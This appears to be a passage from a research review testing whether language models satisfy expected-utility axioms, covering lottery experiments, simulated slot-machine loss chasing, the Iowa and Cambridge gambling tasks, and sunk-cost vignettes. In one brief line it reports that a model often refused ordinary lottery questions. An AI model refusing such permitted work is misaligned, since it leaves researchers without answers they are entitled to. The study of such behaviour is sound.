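But a small error doesn't rule out reversals. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and no lottery's error exceeds 0.01. Mixing lotteries A and B with a third, at a probability of 0.25 for A or B, can still reverse a preference if the utilities of A and B differ by less than 0.10. In the example tree, suppose nothing has a utility of 0, 3000 has 0.75 and 4000 has 1. The gamble's expected utility is then higher by 0.05 at the node, but by only 0.0125 at the start, where errors of 0.01 in opposite directions could reverse the order. A small average error also allows much larger errors for some lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues did not test pairs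 of lotteries before and after a common mixture.

A large error does not prove a violation either. The model's choices between outcomes determine their order, but the distances between their utilities are estimated from how mixed its answers are. Suppose the estimated utilities were the squares of the true ones. The outcomes would still be ranked correctly, but an even chance of outcomes with true utilities 0 and 1 would have an estimated utility of 0.25, while the average estimated utility of its outcomes would be 0.5. The model would fail the test even though it satisfied independence. With implicit lotteries, the error may also come from the probabilities.

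Another of their experiments more closely resembles choice in stages. They wrote 20 small processes in which each of two starting states leads to a good or a bad final state with different probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to those implied by a reward at the final state. This fit disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. The results suggest that the models value some states for their likely outcomes, but the experiment did not compare those states with one-stage lotteries offering the same odds.

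### The same options described differently

A model whose answers depend on how a lottery is described is likely to violate reduction. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models the same lotteries both as stated payoffs and probabilities and as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model had to judge the odds. They also varied the order of the options, presented them as gains or losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. For comparison, 360 people answered the same questions.

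The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes the mean, while the correlations for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the lotteries were of the kind on which people depart most from maximizing the mean. Replacing stated odds with histories of outcomes moderately changed the answers of the leading reasoning models, but greatly changed those of conversational models and most open-weight models, including ones trained to reason.

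A model can choose differently between the formats without violating reduction. Twenty draws from a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning may include 15 wins, and a model that relies only on that history should then estimate 75 percent. Many models behaved more like the mean maximizer with 100 draws than with 20. But conversational models also changed their answers with the order of the options, which carries no information. If such a model values a two-stage lottery differently from a single draw, an experimenter can't conclude that the stages caused the difference.

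A model's preference between two lotteries can also depend on whether it is asked to choose or to name a price. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet ask a higher price for the second. A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 such pairs, with separate sessions for choices and prices. The same reversal appeared in 38.9 percent of comparisons at the lowest reasoning settings and 25.4 percent at the highest. The opposite reversal appeared in 9.5 and 5.3 percent. Noise can't explain the whole pattern, because even if choices and prices had been paired to agree as often as possible, they would have disagreed at least 34.2 percent of the time at the lowest settings and 27.1 percent at the highest. The models were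 rarely inconsistent when one bet was plainly better than the other.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found similar disagreements with no risk involved. They gave six models a short description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked what that person would pay for individual flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also named two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent. If someone would pay 300 dollars for the first room and 250 for the second, and both have the same price, the price of the second should have to fall by 50 dollars.

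No model's average answers all fitted a single set of values. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, 42 to 88 percent of the comparisons between the two kinds of question showed a statistically clear discrepancy, and in 2 to 12.5 percent the answers clearly favoured opposite offers.

Ford and colleagues also divided a change in one feature, such as the length of a flight, into smaller steps and added up the answers. In all six models, the total was further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. This result comes from only four examples, but it suggests that dividing a question into stages can change a model's valuation even when there are no probabilities to multiply. Independence and reduction both assume that an agent has one ranking of its options. When a model's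 ranking depends on how the question is asked, a test of either assumption has to keep the wording and format fixed and change only the stages.

### Models that compute the expected value

As models improve, many work out the mean of each lottery and choose the lottery with the higher mean. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the change by offering models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing against sure sums from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent, which is the sum at which a model switches to the sure option, was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk-neutral because the sums rise in whole tokens, so a model that takes the sure option from 10 upwards switches at about 9.5.

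Many of the newest models Ge and colleagues tested treat almost any decision as arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices depended surprisingly little on what the payoffs were, or on legal and moral constraints in the scenario. Ge and colleagues attribute this tendency to training in mathematical reasoning, because in paired open-weight models the version with that training consistently came closer to maximizing the mean payoff. Tak and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Qwen3-4B without telling it to maximize money. Its choices switched sharply where the gamble's mean payoff passed the sure sum.

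These models satisfy independence trivially, as any expected-utility maximizer does, so the fact that they satisfy it is no evidence about the three premises. They also pass any test of reduction, because averaging utility stage by stage gives the same result as averaging it over the final odds.

Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its attitude to risk varied more with the subject of the decision. Its answers were also less stable. Presenting the sure sums together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by up to 1.46 tokens, but did not change those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The later Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer.

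Risk aversion alone doesn't violate independence, since an agent that maximizes the expected square root of its winnings is risk-averse but satisfies independence. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and with one fixed probability an experimenter can't tell a curved utility from a distorted weighting of probabilities. They acknowledge both limits. They also warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does as an agent, such as whether it will cheat to earn a reward. A lottery prompt states every outcome and its probability, while an agent at work has to notice that it is taking a risk.

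Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models they studied. They described each investment by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of spread, and limited the model's answer to a single token. This format may explain the contrast with the risk-neutral models, since the prompt already supplies the mean and the model has no room to reason before answering. They summarize each model's attitude to risk with a formula that is quadratic in expected return and standard deviation. An agent that applies such a formula to every lottery can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues showed for the mean minus a penalty on variance. Violations may therefore be easier to find in quick answers like these than in long reasoning.

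### Models that recognize the problem

Many textbooks present the choice between a sure 3000 and an 80 percent chance of 4000, usually with the human results and an explanation of why they are inconsistent. A model may have learned this material and could then repeat the human majority's answer or give the consistent answer the textbook recommends, but neither would show how it chooses between unfamiliar lotteries.

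Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to models released in 2023 and 2024. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the human majority on one question of six, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, newer and larger models were more often right. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly. Bini and colleagues suggest that the preference answers became more human-like because of training on human feedback, and that the belief answers became more accurate because of more data and computing power. Recall could produce the same pattern, because textbooks give the majority's choice for preference questions and the correct answer for belief questions. Telling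 the models to think as rational investors using expected utility made their answers slightly more rational.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could separate imitation from choice. Before a model decides whether to accept a series of coin-toss bets, the prompt reports what people did in an earlier experiment. In one version, most people turned down bets unless the gain was clearly larger than the loss. In another, most accepted bets with equal gains and losses. The reported number of participants is either 43 or 10,583. A model with a settled attitude to these bets should make the same choices in every version, while one that imitates should follow the reported majority.

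Changing the numbers also makes the problem harder to recognize, which is why Ge and colleagues altered the classic lotteries. The example tree would work just as well if the agent reached the node with probability 0.28 and then chose between 2650 for sure and a 0.76 chance of 3870. At level 0.85, the gamble has a higher CVaR than the sure payment at the node (2777 against 2650) but a lower one at the start (286 against 405). A capable model may still recognize the structure, so the experimenter should also search its written reasoning for names such as Allais.

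### A test with the example tree

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent and compared the answers. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, tested reduction in people using stated odds and addressed a problem with the payment method. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay out on one of them at random, which turns the session into a lottery over lotteries. With a language model, the experimenter can put each question in a fresh session and mention no such draw.

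The experimenter asks the model to make three choices based on the example tree. The first is between a sure 3000 and a 0.8 chance of 4000. The second is between a 0.25 chance of 3000 and a 0.20 chance of 4000, each decided by a single draw. The third is a staged version of the second, between a 0.25 chance of 3000 and a 0.25 chance of a ticket that pays 4000 with probability 0.8. The experimenter also finds the smallest sure sum the model would accept in place of a 0.20 chance of 4000, first as a single draw and then in two stages.

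| How the model evaluates | 3000 or the gamble | Single draws | Staged version | Sure sum, single draw | Sure sum, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Gamble | 4000 option | 4000 option | 800 | 800 |
| CVaR at 0.85, final odds | Gamble | 3000 option | 3000 option | 235.3 | 235.3 |
| CVaR at 0.85, each stage | Gamble | 3000 option | 4000 option | 235.3 | 359.9 |

The first two questions test independence, and comparing the single draws with the staged version tests reduction. A model that applies CVaR to each stage, like the nested agents, violates both. The actual prompts should use different numbers, and the experimenter can calculate a similar table for them.

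The prompt can describe one random number between 1 and 100 that wins if it is 20 or less, so that the wording stays almost the same across versions. The model learns the number either at once or in two stages, starting with whether it is 25 or less. A third version rewords the one-stage prompt and matches the length of the two-stage prompt. If rewording changes the model's price as much as adding the stages does, the result is not evidence against reduction. The experimenter should also ask separately for the overall chance of winning, because a model that answers 0.8 instead of 0.2 has misread the lottery.

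Whether a model's choices violate independence also depends on what counts as an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the usual human choices between these amounts are compatible with independence if an outcome includes what the other option would have paid. The prompt can rule out this broader definition by stating that only the final payment matters and that nobody will learn what the other option would have paid.

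The test reveals little about a model that maximizes the mean payoff, so the experimenter needs a model with a different attitude to risk. Fine-tuning can produce one. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to choose according to preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels.

Steering can also change how a model weighs probabilities. Tak and colleagues made Qwen3-4B more cautious by prompting it to act afraid, or by adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activity. The prompt was too strong to be useful here, since the model almost stopped gambling and would take the safer option every time. The milder internal change made the model underweight small and moderate probabilities but treat large ones almost correctly, which could reverse its choices in the example tree. If it treated 0.8 as 0.78, it would value the gamble at 3120 and prefer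 it to the sure 3000. If it also treated 0.25 as 0.14 and 0.20 as 0.10, it would value the single draw for 3000 at 420 and the one for 4000 at 400, and prefer the draw for 3000.

The simplest way to give the model an attitude that violates independence is to tell it that it is choosing for a client who judges results by the average of the worst 85 percent of cases. The instruction doesn't specify whether to apply this rule to the final odds or to each stage, so the model's answers to the staged questions would show how it handles compound lotteries, even if it would otherwise have compared means. This may test how the model interprets an instruction rather than what it prefers, but when a model manages someone else's money, that interpretation determines which risks the client takes.

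## Language-model agents in repeated gambles

An agent built on a language model usually runs in a loop. At each step, a program gives the model the text so far, including the task, the agent's earlier actions and their results, and the model writes the next action. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) therefore treats the whole history as the agent's state. A language-model agent can respond to how it reached its current node because every past win, loss and remark is still in its input, whereas a Q-learning agent that looks up its current node in a table can't.

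*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) points out that learning to predict text does not force a model to give equivalent inputs the same output. Later training, which often scores whole episodes, doesn't guarantee this either. An agent that earned the highest possible expected reward would gain nothing by treating equivalent transcripts differently, but real training doesn't reach that maximum. The reward for an episode can also rise while many single choices get no better. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the same transcripts to a small model before and after such training. The trained version completed more tasks, yet it chose the better next action in only 46.8 percent of situations in a coding task and 42.8 percent in a grid game. It did better mainly after errors, where those figures rose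 to 67.3 and 65.7 percent.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that a model may act differently on two transcripts that support the same beliefs because their wording, order or length differs. They propose using a separate program to calculate the probabilities by Bayes' rule and showing the model only the result. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a behaviour was generally more likely in one turn of a conversation with an open-weight model if it had appeared in the previous turn. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an agent that sees its transcript satisfies history-independence.

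### A case where only the path differs

Suppose an agent starts with 100 dollars and plays five rounds of a game with a stated 60 percent chance of winning an amount equal to the stake. It must stake 10 dollars in each of the first four rounds, then chooses its own stake in the fifth.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Win, win, loss, loss | Loss, loss, win, win |
| Balance after each round | 110, 120, 110, 100 | 90, 80, 90, 100 |
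| Chance of winning the next bet | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On both paths the agent has 100 dollars and one bet left. The odds are known, so the earlier rounds provide no further evidence about them. Even if the odds were unknown but fixed, two wins in four rounds would be the same evidence in either order. The rewards already collected give no reason to bet differently either, because the balances are equal and the prompt sets no target. A history-independent agent therefore stakes the same amount on both paths. It stakes all 100 dollars if it maximizes its expected money, or 20 dollars if it maximizes the expected logarithm of its money. An agent that stakes more on path A is chasing losses, and one that stakes more on path B is betting on a winning streak.

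A history-dependent agent can pass this test. The CVaR agent with a threshold fixed at the start would pass, because its threshold and total are the same on both paths. Detecting it still requires changing a branch that did not happen, such as a large prize the agent could have won before the first round.

As in the test of reduction, the experimenter should use many fresh sessions and include a reworded version of path A as a control. The game should also be worth playing. If the odds are known and unfavorable, a capable model may stop betting, which leaves no stakes to compare.

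### Six models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (September 2025, since expanded). They gave six models 100 dollars each to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30 percent of the time and paid three times the stake, so each bet lost 10 percent of the stake on average. The model could stop at any point. In one version every bet was 10 dollars, and in the other the model chose any stake from 5 to 100 dollars that it could afford. Each model played 1,600 games of each version.

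| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average loss with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $7.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27.00 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $16.99 |

The larger range of bets explains only part of the difference. In a further test with three of the models, the fixed bet equalled the largest bet allowed when models chose their own. Letting the models choose still raised their average bankruptcy rate at all four bet limits, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

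These are poor results for an agent that should have stopped at once, but they are not evidence about history-independence. An agent that ignores the past and bets 10 dollars every round until its money runs out will eventually go bankrupt in this game.

The prompts also gave the models several legitimate reasons to consider past rounds. Lee and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize reward, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. When the prompt omitted the chance of winning, past rounds were evidence about it. But ignorance of the odds does not explain most of the losses. In games where the models chose their bets and the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning, LLaMA still went bankrupt 79.0 percent of the time and Claude 32.2 percent.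 Half of those prompts also hinted at a pattern, which could have given a model some reason to study the results. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated the odds had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

### Bets after losses and wins

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing as the increase, from one round to the next, in the share of its balance that a model bet. When models chose their own bets, this share rose by an average of 58 percent after a single loss and 28 percent after a single win. When bets were fixed at 10 dollars, it rose by 10 percent after a loss, only because the balance had shrunk.

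The measure exaggerates the influence of past results because it counts every fall in the share of the balance staked as zero. Suppose an agent with 100 dollars tosses a coin before each round to decide whether to stake 10 or 20 dollars. If it stakes 10 and loses, its share next round rises by 11 or 122 percent. If it stakes 20 and loses, its share either falls, which counts as zero, or rises by 25 percent. The average increase is 40 percent after a loss and 17 percent after a win. This agent ignores past results, yet it would appear to chase both losses and wins. The models' figures are higher, but random variation and a changing balance could account for much of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of the balance and interpret their measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which need not mean larger bets.

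They also tried to find out which freedom mattered by giving LLaMA one more at a time.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose a new stake after a loss, which lets it chase its losses. The results also fit an agent that likes to gamble but wants to adjust its stake to the money it has left. After losing 70 dollars, a model with a fixed stake can only bet its last 30 or stop, whereas a model that can revise its stake can bet 5 dollars and keep playing. Playing more rounds of a losing game makes bankruptcy more likely.

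The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Five of the six models mentioned recovering losses more often when they could choose their bets. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had 70 dollars left, mentioned "the need to recover from the previous loss" and aimed for 100, the amount it had started with. An agent that had reached 70 dollars by winning would be unlikely to give that reason. But such explanations may not reflect what produced the bet, so only the stakes can establish whether past losses affected it.

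### Targets that move

In each round of a second game, models could stop or take one of three gambles, such as a 10 percent chance of nine times the stake or a 50 percent chance of 1.8 times the stake. Asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent and made them choose the riskiest gamble more often. Telling them to maximize reward had almost no effect.

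A target can make risk-taking reasonable. An agent with 66 dollars whose only goal is to reach 100 has to gamble, however it got the 66. As long as the target stays fixed, the agent's choices can depend on its balance and the target alone. But when prompted to set a target, the models raised it during play in 25 to 37 percent of games, counting only goals they stated outright. Two agents with equal balances may then have different targets because one of them was recently richer. Like the CVaR agent's threshold, the target is a stored number that may carry information about the path. An experimenter who compares two paths has to give the agent the same target on both, or no target at all.

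### What the internal features predicted

Lee and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of the two open-weight models, Gemma and LLaMA, into many separate features, and tested whether those features predicted the next bet. After they removed the influence of the balance and the number of rounds played, the features predicted 17 percent of the remaining variation in Gemma's slot-machine stakes (as a share of its balance) and 11 percent in LLaMA's. For the size of the rise after a loss, the figures were 6 and 11 percent. For Gemma, a log of the game alone predicted 14.0 percent of the variation, and adding the features raised this to 20.5 percent.

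Removing the balance rules out the simplest explanation, that the features only track how much money is left. The remaining variation could come from the prompt, the order of wins and losses, or a plan the model formed earlier. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the features predicted whether a model would raise its share after a loss even under combinations of instructions that the researchers had left out when fitting the predictor.

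Pushing the models' internal activity in the direction that best predicted the stakes did not change the bets. The researchers then derived a second direction from the difference in activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones. Removing this direction lowered Gemma's average stake from 6.6 to 2.8 percent of its balance and LLaMA's from 21.1 to 15.9 percent. Adding it raised Gemma's stakes more after a loss than after a win, which suggests that the outcome of the previous round matters. Repeating the test at equal balances, as on paths A and B, would show whether that outcome matters independently of the balance.

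### Known odds and steady bets

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used a fairer game, the Cambridge Gambling Task. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, and the player can see how many are red and how many are blue. The player guesses the colour of the box with the coin and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 percent of the current score, winning or losing that amount. Five models and 120 people each played 64 rounds.

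Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the people, GPT-4o about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lower. All five models almost always picked the more common colour. People bet around 25 percent when the boxes were split six to four and much more when they were split nine to one. The models adjusted their bets less. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent at every split, close to the 95 percent that maximizes the average score. An agent maximizing the expected logarithm of its score would bet about 20 percent at six to four and 80 percent at nine to one. The people's adjustments were closer to this rule, which is sensible for someone who bears the consequences of the bet.

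In this task, a player has few legitimate reasons to consider the past. The player knows the odds, so it learns nothing from earlier rounds, and bets are shares of the current score, so a player with a lower score can still bet the same share. The prompt nevertheless listed all the model's earlier choices and results. If a model bet a different share after a loss than after a win at the same split, it would probably be violating history-independence. Li and colleagues' main analysis compares bets across splits, not across past results, and the model they fitted to the choices has no term for the previous round. Any such effect could only be small for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which bet steadily near 90 percent, but it could be larger for the other models.

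In the same study, the models also outscored people on the Iowa Gambling Task, where players draw from four decks of cards with unknown payoffs. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run. An agent has to use its history because past draws are its only evidence about the decks.

### A rich gambler and a poor one

The effects of the past and the prompt are harder to separate in Dubedy (2026), *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 played up to 50 rounds on slot machines with hidden odds, taking the persona of a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich persona had 10,000 dollars and was told to preserve its wealth, while the poor one had 50 dollars and was told to take calculated risks. The rich persona played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4.

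Dubedy attributes the pattern to prospect theory, in which people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. But the personas differed in both bankroll and goal, and the goals alone could produce the pattern. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a poor persona with the rich one's goal and a rich persona with the poor one's.

Dubedy also reports that the middle-income persona bet about 30 dollars after two or more wins in a row and 25 after losses, and calls this consistent with the hot-hand fallacy, the mistaken belief that a streak will continue. But the odds were hidden, so expecting more wins after a streak need not be a mistake. One machine won 50 percent of the time and another 35 percent. An agent that starts out thinking it is equally likely to be playing either one should assign a probability of 67 percent to the better machine after two wins. This evidence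 could justify the larger bet, and so could the extra money the agent has after winning.

GPT-4.1 may have learned little from its results, since the poor persona's rating of the risk hardly changed over 50 rounds. But this figure pools different machines, so a rise in the ratings for one could have cancelled out a fall for another. The model did rate the 50 percent machine as somewhat fairer than the 35 percent one (60.0 against 54.3 out of 100) without being told which was which.

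### An irrelevant mood

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added something to a model's history that should not affect its choices. Before playing the Iowa task, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness, and the scene stayed in its context. The scene gave no information about the cards, did not change the balance and set no target. The researchers tested four small open-weight models in three agent designs, using the same series of payoffs for the emotional and neutral runs.

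On average, the scenes had no significant effect on how well the agents chose, but anger mattered in some combinations of model and design. When Qwen2.5-7B was shown only a list of past rounds, an angry scene made it settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even among twelve combinations. GPT-oss-20b settled later under the same design. When GPT-oss-20b kept notes on its strategy instead, an angry scene made it slower to switch to better decks if it had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds.

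These effects show that irrelevant text can change an agent's choices, though not in a consistent direction. We can infer less from them about how the agent responds to wins and losses. Once it draws a different card in one run, its evidence and balance also differ, so later differences between the runs may be reasonable reactions to what it has seen since.

### The closest tests so far

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, come closest to comparing paths A and B. They studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and less after one they have settled. They described a past gain or loss to the models as open or settled, then asked for a next bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The models' bets changed with the description but did not follow the human pattern. For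 example, the models bet more after larger settled losses.

The main comparisons were between large losses and either small losses or breaking even, so the amount changed as well as the path. Gemma 3 4B was also given matched pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the outcome was open or settled. The model's internal activity distinguished the two versions, but pairs with a larger difference in activity did not show a larger difference in bets, and pushing the activity towards "settled" did not change the typical bet. The two prompts in a pair may still not have identical futures, because an open loss can shrink. To make the futures identical, the prompt would have to state that the agent will sell at today's price either way.

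Lee and colleagues also tested prompts that included an example game with either cautious or escalating bets. The example did not change the model's own balance or odds. When it chose its own bets, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 21 percent of games after the cautious example and 52 percent after the escalating one. The other models showed no clear difference. An arithmetic error in the examples made escalation look slightly more profitable, so Gemini may partly have been responding to false evidence.

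No published experiment appears to have held the odds, balance and target fixed while changing only the order of a language model's own wins and losses. The models in these studies are several generations behind those in use in late 2026, many are small, and results may not carry over between generations. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that, among gambles involving only gains, GPT-4.1 gambled most, followed by GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o gambled less than either. Many newer models compare expected values in single gambles, and a model that did the same at Lee and colleagues' slot machine would leave immediately if it knew the odds. Even some of the older models did so under certain prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt, and telling the models that stopping maximizes expected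 value cut LLaMA's bankruptcy rate from 82 to 47 percent when it could choose its bets.

Somewhat newer models still bet badly when they had to estimate the chances of winning themselves. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 bet on a full season of English football, with the goal of growing their money as fast as possible. Every model lost money on average, the best one 8 percent, and only 3 of 25 runs made a profit. Past matches are evidence about the teams, so changing strategy after a loss may be sensible. But this goal amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, so the best share of the bankroll to stake on a bet depends on the odds and the agent's estimate of its chances, not on the size of the bankroll. Researchers could therefore look for loss chasing in runs like these by taking bets with the same odds and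 the same estimated chance of winning, and comparing the shares staked after good weeks and after bad ones.

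## Language-model agents and sunk costs

Chasing losses at a slot machine is one case of the wider habit of continuing with something because of what it has already cost. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, and researchers who study it in managers call it escalation of commitment. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives a definition that also works for programs. An agent honours a sunk cost if it continues but would have stopped had it never incurred the cost and everything else were the same. In Doody's example, someone pays 100 dollars for an opera ticket and, on the night, would rather stay at home. She goes because she paid for the ticket, but would have stayed at home if she had found it in the street.

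Both versions of the evening offer the same two options with the same results, so honouring the sunk cost violates history-independence. The words "everything else" exclude misleading comparisons with evenings that offer different options, such as one where she has no ticket and staying at home is sensible because she would have to pay 1000 dollars at the door.

This breach, unlike a resolute chooser's, does not help the agent carry out the plan that was best at the start. Suppose a finished project is worth 100 to an agent, but the agent adds half of what it has already spent when deciding whether to finish. It has spent 60 when a contractor raises the price of finishing to 110. It now values finishing at 130, so it pays and loses 70 overall, when stopping would have limited the loss to 60. One premise of the argument for independence fails for this agent, but the agent still acts against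 its own interests.

An agent often has better reasons to continue a task than the sunk cost itself. Past spending can lower the remaining cost. An agent should not start a task that is worth 100 and costs 150, but if it has already spent 120 because of a bad estimate, it should finish, because the remaining cost is only 30. Past spending can also be evidence of a task's value. The forum post *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* points out that it reflects an earlier estimate of value, which may have rested on information the agent no longer has. For example, an agent's context summary may record forty steps on one approach but not the reason for choosing it.

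Other defences widen what counts as an outcome. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who observes that a person may prefer that other people's sacrifices not be in vain. Doody argues that people reasonably want to tell a flattering story about their choices, since others use such stories to judge who would make a good teammate. He adds that abandoning a project can spoil the story. If the story is part of the outcome, someone who continues a project to protect it is still considering only what can happen from now on. A prompt can give a language model similar reasons to continue a project.

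### A manager's second investment

In 1976 Barry Staw asked people to play an executive who funds one of two company divisions and later has more money to split between them. They were most likely to stay with a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted the task for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and ran 6,500 trials in four studies.

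In the first study's scenario, the model or a predecessor had put $10 million into one of two divisions. Five years later, the model split another $20 million between them. The table gives the average amount that went to the division funded first.

| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

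The large difference between the columns shows the model responding to evidence about the divisions. The difference between the rows is closer to Staw's question. The model gave a failing division about half a million less when it had made the first choice itself, which is the opposite of the human pattern. But somebody had already spent the first 10 million in every trial, so the study tests the effect of who spent it, not the effect of the spending itself. The prompt also told the model to base the split on future earnings, which is close to telling it to ignore sunk costs.

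In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. After bad results, it never endorsed putting the new money into the same division (0 of 500 trials). It endorsed moving the money to the other division in 12.6 percent of trials after bad results and 85.8 percent after good ones. The first finding looks like resistance to sunk costs, but a model following expected earnings would not endorse leaving a successful division more often than a failing one, so it is hard to know what these endorsements measure.

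In the third study, two instances of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. They escalated their commitment to it in 99.2 percent of trials when they were equals, compared with 46.2 percent when one was the vice president and the other could only advise. Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion among peers may amplify the bias.

The allocations behind those rates are unclear. The paper lists the average share that went to the consumer division as 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, but these figures are identical to the escalation rates. It lists the average across all trials as 0.487, although two groups of almost equal size with those averages would give about 0.73. The experiment also had no control condition without an earlier investment. Two similar models that tend to agree with whichever proposal comes first could produce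 a very high rate without giving any weight to the earlier 10 million.

The fourth study put the model under much heavier pressure by casting it as a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years and watched it decline. The executive was also going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay and might lose the job. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget. It gave the division at least 60 percent in 97.45 percent of trials.

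The prompt tied the character's stock options to the failing division, and those options are a future payoff. Suppose each million invested adds 1.5 million to the value of the healthy division and 1 million to the value of the failing one. The company gains more from funding the healthy division, but an executive whose savings rise only with the failing division gains more from funding that one, even if nothing has been invested in it yet.

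The prompt also asked the model to consider its reputation and legacy, the kind of outcomes Doody has in mind. So the first and fourth studies differ in the objective given to the model as well as in the amount of pressure. To isolate the effect of the character's past, an experimenter would have to remove only the twenty years of support and keep the options, the divorce and the tuition bill.

### The same project with and without the expense

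Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied the past expense itself. Gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, decided whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about earlier investment. Bose repeated the comparison in twelve conditions, using a standard business story or invented projects, telling or not telling the model which psychological effect was under study, and assigning one of three personas (none, agreeable or disagreeable). In nine conditions the sentence made no difference to how often the model continued, and in the other three the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points. The corresponding effect in people is about 35 points, although that figure comes from earlier studies with their own materials.

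This is the most direct test of history-independence among the vignette experiments here. The model passed, but the test was easy because the model was told outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Suppose a past expense adds one unit to the appeal of continuing, under the usual logistic formula for noisy choice. If the options are otherwise equal, the expense raises the chance of continuing from 50 to 73 percent. If stopping is otherwise ahead by six units, the expense raises that chance only from 0.2 to 0.7 percent, and 160 answers per condition would be too few to detect the change.

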